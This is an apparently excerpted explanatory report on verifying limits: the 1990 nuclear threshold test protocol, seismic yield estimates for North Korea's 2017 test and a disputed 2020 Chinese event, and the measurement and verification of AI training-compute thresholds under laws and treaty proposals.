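All these thresholds depend on a yield that the host declares in advance, so a dishonest host could try to avoid measurement by declaring a low figure. To hide a test above 150 kilotons this way, it would have to declare 50 or less, understating the yield at least threefold. Even if distant seismology were uncertain by a factor of two, it would have only about one chance in 1,000 of measuring a 150-kiloton test as 50 kilotons or less. With the threshold at 50 kilotons, verifiers could therefore rely on seismology to catch large lies and use the cable for yields nearer the limit, where seismology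 was weaker.

A country that tested only small devices would never have triggered a shock-wave measurement, so the negotiators added a minimum number of tests that the other country could measure each year. In each of the first five calendar years after the treaty took effect, if the host did not hold at least two tests above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure two tests from among those with the highest planned yields. From the sixth year, the minimum fell to one. If the host learned that the other country meant to measure a test of 50 kilotons or less and then postponed that test to the next year, the other country could still measure it, and the measurement did not count towards the next year's minimum.

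Under the protocol, these extra measurements are meant to build confidence and to improve each country's "national technical means", the instruments it operates from outside the other's territory. Improving those instruments' yield estimates is calibration, so the protocol provided for most of what the seismologists had wanted as well as Washington's routine measurements. However, the extra measurements could be made on small explosions, for which the shock-wave method is least accurate.

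The minimum also applied separately to any new test site for its first five years of use. The protocol listed Novaya Zemlya as an existing site, along with Semipalatinsk and Nevada, so this rule did not cover it. If the Soviet Union had moved all its testing to Novaya Zemlya as planned, the ordinary minimum of two tests a year would have served the same purpose.

### Notice and scheduling

These rights required long preparation. According to Lamb, drilling the hole for the device alone took eight to ten weeks, and the monitoring country needed its own hole beside it. After the host announced a test, the monitoring country had to say which activities it would carry out, and it generally could not change that choice later. It could choose again if the host moved the test by more than one minute of latitude (about 1.9 kilometres) or longitude, or raised the planned yield from 50 kilotons or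 less to above 50. If the monitoring country then asked to take part, the host had to wait at least 180 days after the new request before conducting the test, unless both agreed otherwise.

This rule discouraged last-minute changes that might leave the monitors with a cable in the wrong place. It also protected the host from a monitoring country that put off deciding its plans until the test was ready. For each monitored test, a joint working group set the times and durations of the visitors' activities. The visitors could work around the clock, subject to the host's safety rules.

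### Unusual tests

The shock-wave formula assumes a roughly spherical explosion, but a host could violate that assumption, either deliberately or for ordinary experimental reasons. According to calculations cited by van der Vink and Paine, putting the device at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, because energy flows to the other end before it enters the rock.

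The protocol therefore describes a standard arrangement for vertical holes and another for horizontal tunnels. If a test above 50 kilotons fits neither, the monitoring country can demand a reference test, a separate explosion in a standard arrangement. The monitoring country's technicians measure the reference test with a cable, and its seismologists compare the seismic signals of the two explosions. If the cable gives 120 kilotons for the reference test and the unusual test has a P-wave magnitude 0.05 higher, with a slope of 0.75 the unusual test released about 140 kilotons.

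This is the calibration method applied to one difficult case. Analysts no longer need a cable reading from the unusual test, so it does not matter that its shock may be misshapen close to the device. The comparison still works only if both explosions convert about the same share of their energy into seismic waves, which is more plausible if they are in similar rock. To keep the records clean, neither country may hold another test within 15 minutes of a reference test unless both agree.

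A reference test requires the host to carry out an explosion in the right arrangement, so the protocol limits how often the other country can ask for one. A host can announce that a standard test will serve as the reference for a later unusual one. If the monitoring country declines to measure the standard test and the host goes ahead with it, the monitoring country loses the right to demand a reference for the later test. The host cannot stockpile these exemptions, because it can have only one reference test in reserve not yet tied to a specific unusual test.

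The protocol counts several explosions as one test if they occur within a circle two kilometres across and within a tenth of a second. It adds their yields together, so a host could not fire two 100-kiloton devices side by side and claim that each was below the limit. If the other country plans to measure such a group with cables, the canisters must be at least 50 metres apart unless the two governments agree otherwise. The host must also time the explosions so that the monitors can follow each shock for at least 30 metres along their nearest hole, because the shock from one device could otherwise destroy the cable meant for another.

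The two countries also had to agree on special measures before either could hold two tests above 35 kilotons within two seconds of each other, because the seismic waves would overlap. The same applied to a test above 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres (a sphere about 34 metres across), because a large cavity can muffle the seismic signal.

### Slight breaches

A single cable reading just above 150 kilotons would not show whether a test had broken the treaty. The allowance for slight, unintended breaches is in a statement of understanding that went to the Senate with both treaties on 29 July 1976, not in Article I. It covers designers' errors in predicting the yield, not monitors' errors in measuring it, but either could produce a reading of 165 kilotons.

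With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a test of exactly 150 kilotons has nearly a one-in-four chance of being measured at 165 kilotons or more. A government with that result could not tell a lawful test from a slight breach without other evidence, such as an independent seismic estimate. The right to use both methods on the same large test was therefore useful even if neither was much more accurate than the other.

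### Protecting weapon secrets

A foreign team measuring yield at a test shaft could also learn other things about the device. According to Lamb, American weapon tests in the late 1980s had roughly 50 to 250 pipes and cables running from the canisters towards the surface to carry measurements of the device. The monitors' equipment also picks up the electromagnetic burst that starts CORRTEX's clock, and a detailed enough recording of that burst could in principle reveal how the device released its energy over time.

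The protocol limits this risk partly by restricting what the visitors may install. Their sensors go in a separate hole. At an ordinary test, they may use only switches, cables and pieces of cable that show where the shock front is at each moment. Instruments that measure the pressure or motion of the rock provide more information, and the protocol permits them only at tests above 50 kilotons that do not fit a standard arrangement, where the position of the shock front alone might mislead.

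The monitoring country may send only its own nationals to the site and must name them on a list. All its equipment must enter through Travis Air Force Base in California or Sheremetyevo airport in Moscow, unless the two countries agree on another place for a particular test.

Seismic monitoring is less intrusive for the host because the instruments stay far from the device. This was the strongest practical argument for calibrating a site and then monitoring it from a distance. The host also had reason to prefer standard arrangements, because an unusual test could lead the verifying side to use more revealing instruments or demand a second explosion.

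### How little the protocol was used

The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September 1990. Its leaders had agreed beforehand to offer no amendments to a resolution that endorsed both continued weapon testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The treaties took effect on 11 December, but the rights based on planned yield covered only tests held at least 200 days later, from the end of June 1991.

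The Soviet Union conducted its last test seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American technicians never measured a Soviet explosion under the rules that Washington had sought since 1983. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk test site in August 1991. In October Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to testing, which the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, continued.

Of the two countries, only the United States kept testing, and Soviet and later Russian technicians had the right to measure its larger explosions in Nevada. In July 1992 President Bush limited future American tests to six a year. Two months later Congress approved a moratorium until July 1993. By then the yield-based rights had been in force for about fifteen months.

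American monitors never had to use the parts of the protocol written for an uncooperative Soviet host. They did not have to demand a reference test from Moscow, dispute the planned yield of an Arctic explosion or decide whether a cable reading of 165 kilotons justified accusing the Soviet Union of a violation.

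## Estimating yields without calibration or access

The 1990 protocol gave American and Soviet monitors declared yields, rock samples and a hole beside the device. Analysts who study the North Korean and Chinese test sites have none of these. They know that North Korea's explosions were nuclear because its government announced them, but they disagree about how large the biggest one was. In one Chinese case, they disagree about whether a nuclear explosion took place.

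### North Korea's largest test

North Korea conducted six underground tests at its Punggye-ri site between 2006 and 2017. The US Geological Survey gave the last one a magnitude of 6.3. According to ScienceBlog's *2017 North Korean nuclear test 10x larger than previous tests*, published scientific estimates of the last test's yield ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons, and US intelligence reportedly estimated 140 kilotons. A later study, co-written by the seismologist Thorne Lay, gave a range of 148 to 328 kilotons, with a best estimate of about 250.

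With a slope of 0.75, a tenfold range in yield corresponds to 0.75 magnitude units. Random reading errors cannot explain a gap that wide, because averaging over many stations reduces them to a few hundredths of a unit. Most of the spread probably comes from how analysts converted magnitude into yield, though agencies may also have published somewhat different magnitudes for the test.

Without a calibration explosion at Punggye-ri, analysts had to use a conversion from magnitude to yield developed for another test site. The five published relations for Semipalatinsk give yields from about 200 to 340 kilotons for a body-wave magnitude of 6.3. If the mantle under Punggye-ri weakened P waves as much as the mantle under Nevada does, the same magnitude would mean a yield of about 860 kilotons.

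The local rock also makes yield estimates less certain. Its type, temperature and water content affect how much of the explosion's energy becomes seismic waves, as does the shape of the access tunnel. The area has few natural earthquakes, so seismologists have little other evidence of how the ground there transmits waves. Lay and his colleagues used satellite images and other information to work out the type of rock. They estimated the share of energy that enters each type using data from instruments right beside American explosions in different kinds of rock.

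An analyst who does not know the depth of an explosion can often explain the same signal with several combinations of depth and yield. The weight of the rock above resists the growth of the cavity, so a deeper explosion of the same yield tends to produce weaker waves. Depth also changes when the surface echo arrives within the recorded P wave.

Lay's team narrowed the possibilities by comparing all six explosions. They reasoned that the outgoing waves should look alike once the echo was removed, so they calculated the echo for different depths and yields and looked for the combination that made the signals match. Steven Gibbons, a geophysicist not involved in the study, was most impressed by how similar the resulting waveforms were.

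This comparison gives the relative sizes of the tests more accurately than their yields in kilotons, because the unknown constant for the site cancels out, as it does in calibration. Gibbons said that if North Korea revealed that its second test of 2016 was exactly 25 kilotons, seismologists could accurately calculate the yields of the others. Lay put the largest earlier tests at around 20 kilotons, about a twelfth of the estimated 250 for the 2017 test. If those earlier tests were really 25 kilotons, the 2017 test would be about 310.

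The ratios can also be wrong. With a slope of 0.75, explosions of 20 and 250 kilotons differ by 0.82 magnitude units. With a slope of 0.9, the same difference would imply that the larger explosion had only about eight times the yield of the smaller one. Differences in depth can also distort the comparison, so the team modelled the echo instead of relying on magnitudes alone.

The study's range equals 220 kilotons multiplied or divided by about 1.5. That is close to the factor of 1.5 to 1.6 that the Office of Technology Assessment expected from distant stations measuring tests at the uncalibrated Soviet site, although the two may not use the same confidence level. Gibbons doubted that anyone could narrow the range much without more information from North Korea.

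US intelligence usually gives its yield estimates an uncertainty of a factor of two, so its figure of 140 kilotons means roughly 70 to 280, which overlaps most of the study's range. The 150-kiloton limit does not bind North Korea, but if it did, the American estimate would suggest compliance, while almost all of the study's range would indicate a violation.

### The event of 22 June 2020

China's last announced test was in 1996, the year it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests to conceal them and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes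 this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

On 17 February DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Six days later, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira's *Nuclear Testing* (2026), he told the Geneva conference that the record indicated a single explosion and did not fit an earthquake or mining.

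Outsiders could check this accusation more easily than the one President Reagan made in 1984, when the administration named no test or yield. Yeaw gave a time and a magnitude, and the station belongs to an international network. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, independently found the signal and confirmed that its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, which can indicate an explosion. An explosion pushes outwards and so produces mainly P waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways along a fault, usually produces stronger S waves.

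But an earthquake does not send out the same waves in every direction, and a single station may lie where the P waves are strong and the S waves weak. NORSAR warned of this in a statement that Liang quotes. It could not locate the event precisely and could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the event might still be natural.

Earlier false alarms support this caution. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reviews several small events near Novaya Zemlya that media reports called possible Russian tests. One of them, a magnitude 3.5 event in August 1997, at first looked like an explosion. Data from more stations then placed it under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and later work identified it as an earthquake. The study advised analysts to use all available data rather than rely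 on stations in a narrow range of directions.

Stronger signals make this much easier. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese site. Its waves were about 100 times as high as those of the 2020 event, so the researchers could compare records from stations across central Asia. The waves looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

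### The monitoring network's two statements

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) operates the network that includes Makanchi. On 6 February the CTBTO (2026) said its network could detect nuclear tests of about 500 tons or more. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) reports that the CTBTO also said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question.

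China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this as proof that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The CTBTO's statement did not support that conclusion, because a smaller explosion could have escaped identification. Li also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, which may be a reason to distrust the timing of the US accusation but does not change the seismic record.

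In a second statement, on 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 GMT. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the organisation said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

Stone (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, notes that an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity can produce two closely spaced jolts, but so can earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which counts against a collapse because it would have to occur at the site of the explosion. However, locations based on such weak signals could be wrong by tens of kilometres.

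Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a more sensitive method, which looks for waves that resemble those of known events nearby. He found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, a pattern he thought suggested mining and other industry. If those hours are in GMT, the disputed event occurred within the same period. Kitov's search does not show what happened at 09:18, because he knew only the date of the alleged test and analysts had not yet reviewed his candidates. But the results indicate how many small events a routine catalogue can miss. He estimates that the catalogue for this region is complete only down to about magnitude 4.

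Satellite images have not settled the question. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area taken in March 2020 and three days after the event, and saw no significant change. They point out that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in that tunnel without leaving visible signs. American officials may have secret evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether they did.

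### How decoupling muffles an explosion

Decoupling means setting off a nuclear device in a large underground cavity to weaken its seismic waves. In an ordinary test, the device sits close to the rock, and the shock crushes the rock and pushes it permanently outwards. In a cavity, the hot gas first spreads through the empty space, so the pressure on the walls is much lower. If the cavity is large enough, the walls mostly spring back instead of breaking.

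Decoupling reduces slow vibrations by a factor of up to 70, but fast ones by a factor of only about 7 to 10. An ordinary explosion disturbs a wide region of rock, which generates slow vibrations more effectively than fast ones, so decoupling removes a larger share of the slow ones. Monitors need nearby stations to use this difference, because fast vibrations fade quickly with distance.

Both superpowers tested the idea. The United States fired its Sterling test in a Mississippi salt dome, and the Soviet Union set off an explosion in an existing salt cavity at Azgir. Kitov writes that the Azgir explosion was not detected seismically outside the Soviet Union.

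Rock seems to conceal a test less well than salt. The National Research Council's 2012 study gives maximum reduction factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock, and Kitov cites 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-shaped cavities. How much China could have hidden at Lop Nur therefore depends partly on the site's geology. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. Salt at the surface does not prove that there is a thick layer at test depth, so the lower figures seem safer unless someone identifies such a layer.

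The size of the cavity is another obstacle. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. The necessary volume grows roughly in proportion to yield, so a 150-kiloton explosion would need a radius of about 106 metres. Cheating on the 150-kiloton limit this way would have required an enormous excavation. A country hiding a test of a few hundred tons would need a much smaller cavity, but it would still have to keep radioactive gas from leaking through cracks in the rock. Kitov thinks such leaks would reveal a test outside thick salt.

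### What a magnitude of 2.75 could mean

The 2012 study considers mb = 4.45 + B log Y suitable for Lop Nur. B is about 0.75 for explosions larger than a kiloton, partly because testers usually bury larger devices more deeply. For much smaller explosions, the study assumes that testers would bury devices no shallower than in one-kiloton tests, and sets B to 1.0.

At magnitude 2.75, the slope of 1.0 gives about 20 tons for an explosion in close contact with the rock:

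Y = 10^((2.75 − 4.45)/1.0) ≈ 0.02 kilotons

A slope of 0.75 gives about 5 tons. The next table multiplies these figures by the reduction factors for different cavities, treating each factor as a reduction in the explosion's apparent yield.

| How the explosion took place | Slope of 0.75 | Slope of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| In close contact with the rock | 5 tons | 20 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity, reduction of 5–10 | 27–54 tons | 100–200 tons |
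| Large cavity in hard rock, reduction of 20–40 | 110–220 tons | 400–800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt, reduction of 70 | 380 tons | 1,400 tons |

If the event was a nuclear explosion, the same signal could therefore have come from a yield of a few tons or of more than a kiloton. Dando gave NPR a similar range, with perhaps tens of tons if the explosion was not muffled and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if it was.

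These estimates rest on weaker evidence than those seismologists made for Shagan River. A magnitude of 2.75 is 1.7 units below that of a one-kiloton explosion, and there are few explosions of known yield in that range to check the relation between magnitude and yield. At small yields, testers can also more easily change the surroundings of the device, which alters how much energy enters the rock. The signal was also too weak for analysts to average it over dozens of stations. The table can show what a muffled test might have looked like, but it is not evidence that one took place.

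### Why a zero limit changes the problem

A complete ban, unlike the 150-kiloton limit, prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. A 5-ton nuclear explosion violates it, but a mine blast or earthquake of the same magnitude does not. Verification therefore depends mainly on identifying whether a seismic event was a nuclear explosion, and less on estimating its yield.

A chemical explosion can produce seismic waves similar to those of a nuclear one, so monitors need other evidence to show that an explosion was nuclear, such as radioactive gas or samples from the site. The 1996 treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it, including China and the United States.

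The Office of Technology Assessment explained in 1988 that smaller explosions are harder to monitor because more earthquakes and industrial blasts are of similar size, there are more ways to hide a test, and more local conditions can strongly affect the signal. It concluded that monitors would never be able to identify every small explosion with confidence from seismic data.

Yield still matters for judging how serious a missed test would be. The 2012 study, as Liang summarises it, found that tests below 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple low-yield designs. Tests from 100 tons to a kiloton could also help designers improve or check more advanced weapons. The possible yields for the Lop Nur event include values both below and above 100 tons.

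A limit of zero is also less clear than it sounds. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test. Liang says the negotiating countries all understood it to prohibit any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. Even on that reading, an experiment could violate the treaty while releasing too little energy for a distant seismometer to detect. The United States conducts plutonium experiments in Nevada that it says do not produce such a chain reaction, so work at a test site is not evidence of a violation.

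Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States insists on testing, it could seek an agreement to permit and monitor very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. That limit would match the size the CTBTO says its network can identify, but monitors would again have to estimate yields, in the range where the methods are weakest. A muffled explosion above the limit could also look like a permitted one below it.

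### New experiments and possible visits

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to improve detection of decoupled tests. According to the NNSA (2026), researchers recorded ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They also added tracer materials to the charge and collected gas samples, which can help show how radioactive gas might escape from a nuclear test.

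The experiment should help because analysts know what exploded and where, which they do not know for the Lop Nur event. They can use the results to check models of how a muffled explosion registers on different instruments. But the Nevada explosion was chemical and took place in different surroundings, so its results may not apply directly to a nuclear test in China. The experiment also cannot supply the clear records from other stations that analysts lack for June 2020.

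Access to the Chinese site might become possible. On 6 October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, an idea China first raised, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The talks also covered test sites but remained informal, and Reuters could not confirm the report, according to *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha).

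A visit six years after the event might reveal a suspicious cavity, but it would be hard to show when it was used. Visitors could learn more about future events if China let them install seismometers and record chemical explosions of known size at Lop Nur. Analysts could then compare a new signal with blasts at the same site, instead of relying on a relation fitted mostly to much larger nuclear explosions.

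## Measuring AI training compute against a limit

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each usually a single multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip or a cluster of chips performs each second. Total compute is the average speed multiplied by the running time, so a small cluster can reach the same total as a large one if it runs longer.

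Regulators use this total as a rough guide to what a model can do. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, explain that the drafters would rather limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a lower figure of 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model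 that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, counts as general-purpose. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered cloud companies hosting fast-networked clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later that year, California enacted a law that defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main requirements, in force since January 2026, are that large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

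None of these laws caps compute, so a developer that files its reports and manages its risks may train a model of any size. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, compares three bills before Congress, none of which is law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, comes closest to a federal cap. It would let a regulator make companies adhere to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is an obvious input.

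Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These financial thresholds would spare small companies, which were the concern of David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, when he criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher.

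Actual caps appear in treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals and found that four give numbers: the draft by Scher and colleagues and three others from 2025, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
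| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | 10^25 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s |

The limits set by the prohibitions on total compute differ by a factor of a thousand. If Sacks's figure is right, the highest limit would stop training runs from growing much beyond today's largest, while the lowest would ban any run above a thousandth of that size.

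The limits on speed are easier to check. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s equals the peak speed of 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. An inspector could enforce it by counting chips, without knowing what they had computed or for how long. A cluster of that size would need more than three years at peak speed to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Any fixed compute limit will also become outdated. Ansari reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months, and one group of researchers recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it would not catch ordinary models. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cap meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would have to fall over time. A reporting threshold may therefore need to rise while a safety cap falls, even if both start at the same number.

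### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model. For a dense transformer, the standard design in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word),

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

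The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips sometimes wait for data from memory or from other chips, and runs stop and restart when parts fail.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so the cluster could deliver at most 2.592 × 10^25 FLOP.

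| Utilisation | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.65 × 10^25 | 35% below |
| 38.6% | 1.00 × 10^25 | equal |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^25 | 30% above |

An outside observer who knows the exact number of chips and the exact running time, but knows only that utilisation was between 25 and 50 per cent, cannot tell whether the run was above or below 10^25. In practice the observer would also be unsure of the chip count and running time. If each of these is uncertain by a factor of 1.2 and utilisation by a factor of 1.41, and the errors are independent, the compute estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. This is roughly the uncertainty seismologists expected at the uncalibrated Soviet test site.

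The developer can measure its compute much more accurately because it has its own logs. Under the European guidelines it may use either method, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size matters near the threshold, since a run reported at 0.8 × 10^25 could have used 1.04 × 10^25. The larger problem is that the accurate figure comes from the developer, which is itself subject to the limit. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking developers' reported compute.

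### What counts as training compute

Both methods assume that everyone agrees which operations to count, but people may disagree about, for example, the number format. Chips can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. According to the draft treaty, 16 H100s would take around one week to reach its monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. That would require close to full utilisation with 16-bit numbers, but only about 50 per cent, a realistic level, with 8-bit numbers. An observer who assumes the wrong format can therefore be wrong by a factor of two on that account alone. A treaty would also have to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

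Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, compared with about six to train on it. If the model that writes the data is as large as the model being trained, writing all the data adds about a third to the training compute, and more if the developer discards much of the output. Under the preamble to the AI Act, this compute counts toward the total, as does compute for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose.

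The compute used in reinforcement learning departs further from the standard formula. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system rates them, and the developer trains the model on the results. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, each token used for training takes 20 operations per parameter to generate and select, plus six for the training itself. The total of 26 is more than four times what the formula gives.

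Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to research that Ansari cites, so regulators could hardly track every case. The European guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change is significant. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If the modifier cannot estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty is much stricter and bans further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may then be more capable than its compute total suggests, unless the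 rules count the larger model's training in that total.

Finally, a model can perform better when it uses more compute on each answer, for example by reasoning at length or choosing the best of several attempts. A limit on training compute does not cover this. Training is also becoming harder for monitors to distinguish from use, because a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning does much the same work as one answering customers. Research also uses compute that may not belong to any particular model. A panel advising California's governor has recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

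### Finding the chips

A verifier has to know where the chips are before checking what they do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The researchers identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, though they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. That million is a loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and isn't evidence that one exists.

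Large data centres are identifiable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are uncommon on buildings that small. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and an entire 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre container. In one very small test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

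The next table combines these sizes with the hardware method, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

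A cap of 10^27 therefore concerns facilities that satellites can easily see, unless their owner works hard to hide them. With a cap of 10^24, a site that looks like a small hospital could break the limit within a month. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock. The records also reveal the activities of many customers unconnected to AI.

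In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for data centres. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and only three produce the high-speed memory those chips need. Ansari rates a chip registry as achievable in the near term. A registry would reveal who buys chips and how many, which companies and governments may consider sensitive.

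A register of AI chips can become inaccurate after the chips are sold. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped there.

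A trusted server could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Using several servers narrows the area. One study that Ansari cites estimated that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals only a chip's rough location, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip.

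### Declarations and inspections

The simplest check needs no new technology. Each country declares its data centres, and inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it takes many people and gives only occasional views of what happens inside. Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. Inspectors who cannot establish what a site is doing can at least confirm that it is switched off.

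A chip count gives only one of the four quantities in the hardware formula. The billing records that cloud companies already keep give another, the hours customers use. But these records do not cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself, and a customer can spread work over several providers. Inspections and billing records also reveal a site's layout, security and customers to outsiders.

Software can use power and network readings to guess whether a cluster is training a model. Such classifiers have reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests with cooperative users. No systematic tests have shown how well they would work against a user trying to mislead them, which is the case a treaty has to deal with.

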